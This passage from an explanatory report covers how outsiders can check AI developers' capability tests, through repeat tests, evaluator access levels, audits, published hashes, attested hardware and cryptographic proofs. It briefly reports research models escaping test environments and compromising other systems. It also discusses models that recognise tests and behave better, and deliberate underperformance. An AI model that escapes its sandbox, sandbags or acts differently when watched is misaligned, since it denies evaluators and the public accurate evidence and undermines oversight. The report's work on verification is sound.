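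Reed and colleagues think developers should publish, before a test, a list of results that would indicate a much higher risk than expected. They would not make the list binding, because new information might justify another interpretation, and companies that prefer an overall judgement could still use one. A developer that departed from its list would have to explain why, and readers could decide whether to believe the explanation. But no reporting standard can settle how much risk is acceptable. Two people could read the same complete report, agree that the model gives one novice in ten real help with a virus, and still disagree about whether to release the model.

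## Checking a result from outside by repeat tests, audits and cryptographic proof

Even when a report is complete, readers must take the developer's word that the test happened as described. Holz raised this problem in the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?* after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits the companies for reporting these incidents, but no outsider could have discovered, reproduced or verified them.

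Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 10 of 50 cyber exercises, or 20%, and therefore stays below a threshold of 50%. An outsider may want to check four things:

- **The model:** the score came from the model the developer names, not from an earlier or weaker version.
- **The protocol:** the developer used the tasks, prompts, tools and number of attempts that it reports.
- **The grading:** the model really solved 10 exercises, no more and no fewer.
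- **The conclusion:** a score of 20% on this test is a good reason to think the model lacks the capability.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading AI safety tests as scientists read papers, by asking what the experiment measured and which claims the measurement supports. An outsider who confirms what a test measured can still reject the conclusion drawn from it.

| Method | Model | Protocol | Grading | Conclusion |
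|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat test through the developer's interface | No, because the developer controls which model answers | Only by comparing results | Yes, on the new answers | Yes, by trying other prompts and tasks |
| Evaluator embedded in the company | Yes, with access to the company's systems | Yes, from the logs | Yes, from the transcripts | Yes, but the public learns of it only if the evaluator may publish |
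| Hash published before the test | Only if someone also hashes the weights that ran | Shows that the tasks or the plan did not change | No | No |
| Test in attested hardware | Yes, if the software also hashes the weights | Yes, for the steps inside the hardware | Shows that the agreed grader ran | No |
| Cryptographic proof | Yes | Yes, for the prompts and outputs | Shows that the agreed grader ran, if the proof covers it | No |

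### Repeat tests and levels of access

Outsiders need access to a model to repeat a test on it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access by how much of the model evaluators can reach, what the developer tells them and how long they have. Black-box access lets evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes from a version without refusal training. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next token, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access lets them read and change all of the model's internal states.

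The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means in practice, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as the system prompt and yes-or-no statements about internal tests | A minor update or a low-risk model |
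| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as test methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and transcripts | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Grey-box access, which lets an evaluator read token probabilities, can make a repeat test much more precise. Suppose a model picks the right letter on a multiple-choice question 45% of the time. An evaluator with black-box access sees only a right or wrong answer on each attempt, while one with grey-box access sees the 45% directly. This removes the effect of luck in the model's answers without repeated runs. Grey-box access helps much less with agents, because their success depends on thousands of tokens and on how their tools respond.

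Black-box access also rules out fine-tuning, one of the main checks for refusals and deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators need white-box access because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would after release. Apollo would benefit from such access, but its argument is sound, since outputs alone can't show whether a model behaved well because it noticed the test.

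An outsider who repeats a test through the developer's interface also can't be sure which model is answering. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out that users of a hosted model receive only text, so they can't tell whether the company has substituted another model or compressed the weights more than it advertised. A lower score on the repeat test could result from either a different model or a different protocol.

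Time is often the main limit on outside tests. Under the Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four, so it reduced the scope of its assessment. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They say that in three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new methods, build their own scaffolds or rerun failed tests. A quick repeat test therefore tends to miss what the developer's own tests missed. But during a longer test, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the evaluators had.

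### Confidentiality, embedded evaluators and audit laws

Evaluators also depend on the developer for permission to publish their findings. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could review METR's report before publication. Such a review can keep dangerous details and trade secrets from being published, but readers can't tell what else it removed. Charnock and colleagues report that in an earlier evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that the company's internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This assurance is better than none, because if it were false, OpenAI would have lied on the record, but it doesn't let METR see how close those results were to a threshold.

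METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. NPR reports that METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Such ties are hard to avoid because the field has only a few dozen organisations, and people with the right skills have often worked at the companies. The ties are a good reason to have several evaluators with different sources of access, though they don't show that METR's results are wrong.

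In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees. The news agency ANI had described OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as pledging to match this, while NPR reports that he was interested in a similar arrangement. Embedded evaluators could compare the tested model with the released one, read the logs and look for runs the company left out of its report. But Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic in which it promotes Anthropic's products to other companies, and neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

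Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a White House accord. They pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Both commitments are voluntary, and a company could probably meet the second by having an outsider audit its procedures, without letting anyone repeat a test.

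Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and that only a legal mandate would change this. NPR adds that no law requires outside evaluations, although Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, makes large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any. Even a mandatory audit may not check a test's conclusion, because an auditor who confirms that a company followed its own safety policy has checked the protocol, but the company still chose the tasks and the threshold.

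Giving evaluators access to a company doesn't by itself produce evidence, a point Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title. An embedded evaluator might spend months reading logs and publish only that the company's process was sound. To give outsiders usable evidence, the agreement between the company and the evaluator should specify in advance which questions the evaluator will answer and which records it will examine. It should also let the evaluator report disagreements without the company's consent.

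### Whether companies act on outside findings

A finding also has to reach someone who will act on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 179 findings of significant risk in particular companies or their models. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

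The companies may still have acted on some of the 154 warnings. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a model change or new safeguard, that the company publicly attributed to the finding, so a quiet fix was recorded the same way as no action. But outsiders can't verify a quiet fix, and a company that wants credit for one only has to publish a few lines saying what it changed and why.

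Governments also rarely forced a change. In a slightly larger set of 211 adverse findings, the Belfer Center documented some policy response to 40, but only one involved binding action.

### Publishing a hash before the test

Cryptography can replace some of the trust that these arrangements require. The simplest tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and with a good hash function nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same one. An evaluator can use this to prove that it didn't alter a secret test set after seeing the results:

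1. The evaluator adds a long random number to the file of questions and answers, computes the hash and publishes it with the date.
2. It runs the test while keeping the file secret.
3. It later reveals the file and the random number to an auditor or the public.
4. Anyone who has them can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

The random number prevents anyone from working out the answer key by guessing. An answer key for ten four-choice questions has only 4^10, or about a million, possible versions, so without the random number a laptop could hash them all in seconds and find the one that matches.

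The evaluator can also reveal one question without revealing the rest. It hashes each question separately, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left, which it publishes. For a set of 600 questions, ten more hashes are enough to show that a given question was in the set. A test maker that retires some questions each year could use this to prove that it had not rewritten them before releasing them.

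A developer can commit to a model in the same way by publishing a hash of its weights. If Anthropic had published hashes of both versions of Claude Sonnet 4, outsiders could have seen for themselves that the uplift figure came from a different version than the released one. But a hash of the weights doesn't show that those weights produced the test answers. A company could also publish hashes of ten test plans and later reveal only the one that gave a convenient result. A public register that accepts one plan per test would prevent this.

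### Running the test in attested hardware

Anyone with both a model's weights and the test questions could run the test, but developers rarely share their weights, and evaluators want to keep their questions secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that the evaluator's secrecy matters as much as the developer's, because without it the evaluator's independence or results are hard to fully trust. A developer that saw the questions in a dangerous-capability test could train its model to fail those questions while leaving the capability intact.

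Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a way for both sides to keep their secrets. They run the test in a secure enclave, a protected environment whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. During manufacture, the chip receives secret numbers from which it derives a signing key, and the manufacturer vouches for that key with a certificate. The test then proceeds as follows:

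1. One party rents a machine with such chips. This gives it no special power except to switch the machine off.
2. As each layer of software loads, the machine hashes it. The chip signs the list of hashes, and this signed statement is the attestation.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those it expects. It can build the software from the public source code itself to find out what the hashes should be. Each party also supplies a fresh random number that the statement must contain, so nobody can reuse an old one.
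4. The developer sends its weights and the code that runs the model over an encrypted connection, and the evaluator sends its questions and grading code. Each can black out the secret parts of its code, but those parts may call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Both parties approve the code they can see, and the enclave runs the test.
6. The evaluator receives the overall scores, and the parties shut the enclave down, which destroys the key to its memory.

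In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test with a company's secret model and an outsider's secret questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the weights of a Gemini Flash-Lite model, and Google could not see their prompts. The evaluators were Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. That trial tested GPT-2, a small and long outdated model, on a test set of five rows.

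Extending the pilot to dangerous-capability tests of frontier models is a bigger obstacle than the extra computation. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation below 5%, a figure they take from work published in 2023. The pilot used one of Google's lighter models on an H100 graphics chip (GPU), and its questions concerned harmful content rather than dangerous capabilities. For a frontier model that runs across many chips, the protected boundary would have to include every chip and the connections between them. An agent that needs internet access would be harder still to test, because the scheme depends on controlling everything that leaves the enclave.

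The parties have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of each other, and they also depend on the software having no exploitable flaw. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the manufacturer to break the guarantees. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators were relying on the manufacturer not to help Google. Renting the machine from another cloud company would have given them a stronger guarantee.

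The approved list of functions stops the developer's hidden code from sending out the questions, but it may not stop that code from making the model perform worse, because adding random noise to a calculation needs no network connection. A developer that wants a low score on a dangerous-capability test could hide such a step. The evaluator could guard against this by insisting on seeing all the code that runs the model, or by including some ordinary questions on which it already knows how well the model does.

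If only overall scores leave the enclave, nobody outside can read the transcripts. In the international joint exercise, people found the broken file names and missing internet connections by studying the logs. Without transcripts, the same faults could go unnoticed in an attested test, even though its signature is valid. The parties could agree to release a random sample of transcripts to an auditor they both trust, although each released transcript reveals a little of both sides' secrets.

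A company could also submit one model for testing and deploy another. *Attestable Audits* (2025) addresses this by publishing the attested results in a public registry, which lets users verify that they are using the audited model. Its prototype runs standard benchmarks on the openly released Llama 3.1.

### Proving that a committed model gave the answers

A cryptographic proof can link a model to its answers without anyone having to trust a chip manufacturer. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then runs the model on a prompt and produces a proof that those weights generated the output from that prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights, and a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about them.

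*NanoZK* (2026) builds a separate proof for each layer of the network, so many machines can work on different layers at once. The developer hashes the values that pass from each layer to the next and proves that each layer turned its input into its output correctly. The verifier checks every layer's proof and checks whether the commitment matches the model the developer announced.

The verifier doesn't have to repeat the calculation because a false result is very likely to fail a random check. Many of these systems express the calculation as polynomials. Two different polynomials in one variable, of degree d at most, can agree at no more than d points. If the verifier picks one of q possible points at random, the probability that a false polynomial goes unnoticed is therefore

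P(miss) ≤ d / q.

For a polynomial of degree one million and 2^124 possible points, the chance of error in a single check is less than 1 in 2^104. Sable draws many of its random checks from roughly that many points. A full proof consists of many such checks, and Solberg puts Sable's overall chance of error at 1 in 2^103, under standard assumptions about the hash function.

The computation needed to produce a cryptographic proof has fallen quickly, but it is still far more than running the model takes. In the table, the figures for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and those for Anthropic's FlashProve come from Solberg's comparison of it with his own system.

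| System | Model | Speed of proving | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens per second | About 19 MB | Yes |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an output as to compute it. At public GPU rental prices, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents, which is affordable for a set of short questions. An attempt at AISI's simulated network attack can use 100 million tokens. If Sable proved them in sequences of 16,384 tokens, the longest Solberg measured, proving one attempt would take a single GPU about four weeks and cost about $1,700. Proving ten attempts by a much larger model would cost far more, and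 agents often need longer sequences.

FlashProve handles a model more than ten times as large, but by default each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens and checks only the last step, the model's choice of the next token. That suits a multiple-choice test, where the answer can be a single letter. At the speed in the table, proving the answers to 300 such questions would take about 46 minutes. For longer answers, an optional policy checks every token, but its standard is looser than requiring each token to be the model's top choice.

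Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. A single large test could require about 76,000 proofs of 16,384 tokens each, if it had 50 exercises, ten attempts at each and the joint exercise's budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Solberg therefore recommends the current system only for models with public weights.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that gives up some certainty for speed. The developer commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals those along a path through the network. The verifier checks them in about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. But the check covers only part of the calculation, and each proof reveals some of the weights.

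The initial commitment to a model's weights can also be slow. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a developer trained a model, took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters to commit to models of up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a model with 400 billion parameters would take 14 to 16 hours, but only once per version.

The model covered by the proof also differs slightly from the original. Ordinary inference uses rounded decimal numbers, and the results can change with the hardware and the order of the calculations. Sable and FlashProve use exact whole-number arithmetic instead. On one set of texts, Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a knowledge test and a mathematics test. Even a difference this small could change a verdict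 near a threshold if the company deploys the original.

### A valid proof of a badly run test

Suppose the developer in the opening example publishes hashes of the model's weights and of the 50 exercises. It gives the model a one-line prompt, no tools and one attempt at each exercise, and the model solves 10. The developer then publishes a zero-knowledge proof of all 50 answers and of the program that graded them. An outsider can now be almost certain that this model scored 20% under this protocol with this grader.

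A red team later gives the same model a command line, a better prompt and ten attempts per exercise, and the model solves 32. The original proof is still valid, because nothing in it was false. But outsiders could learn very little from the 20% score about what an attacker could do with the model, and the conclusion that the model stays below 50% was wrong.

More proofs of low scores would not solve this, because an attacker might use a prompt the developer never tried. A proof of a high score is much more informative. If a developer or a red team proves that the committed model solved 32 exercises, nobody can dismiss the result by claiming someone used another model or invented the answers. Critics would only have to check whether the exercises were sound and whether the model had seen the solutions.

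Proofs and attested hardware are therefore most useful when outside evaluators also have access to the model. The developer could commit to its weights and let evaluators submit their own prompts and scaffolds, with a proof or attestation for each answer. The evaluators would know they had tested the right model and could spend their time looking for a better prompt.

### Verification between states

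Governments already depend on each other for access to models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests them before release under voluntary agreements with mostly American developers. According to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, reports in September 2026 said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October, the UK's AI minister said the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume any arrangement is permanent.

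Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a US-led standards body that would review frontier models from any country, whether or not their weights are public. Companies would at first volunteer their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would update its tests every quarter, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. He suggested this could be a starting point for international consensus. Rival states might not accept American testers, though, especially if a test required access to the models' weights.

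The technical methods could help here because neither side has to reveal its weights or its questions. A government's cyber exercises may contain attack methods it has never disclosed, so it has an even stronger reason for secrecy than a company with a private benchmark. Suppose two rival states agree that neither will allow the release of a model that can breach 8 of 40 simulated hospital networks. Each could use its own secret networks to test the other's model.

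Attested hardware would be hard for such rivals to accept. Most advanced AI chips come from American companies, and another government would have to trust that the US government had not obtained a manufacturer's signing keys. A cryptographic proof avoids this problem because each side can check it on its own computers with its own software. But current proof systems would have difficulty with long agent runs, and the governments would have to agree on whole-number versions of their models.

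Neither method can show that a state has declared all its models. A government could submit a harmless model, provide valid proofs of its low score and keep a more dangerous one in another data centre. The other state could detect this only through inspections, intelligence or some way to account for large numbers of chips.
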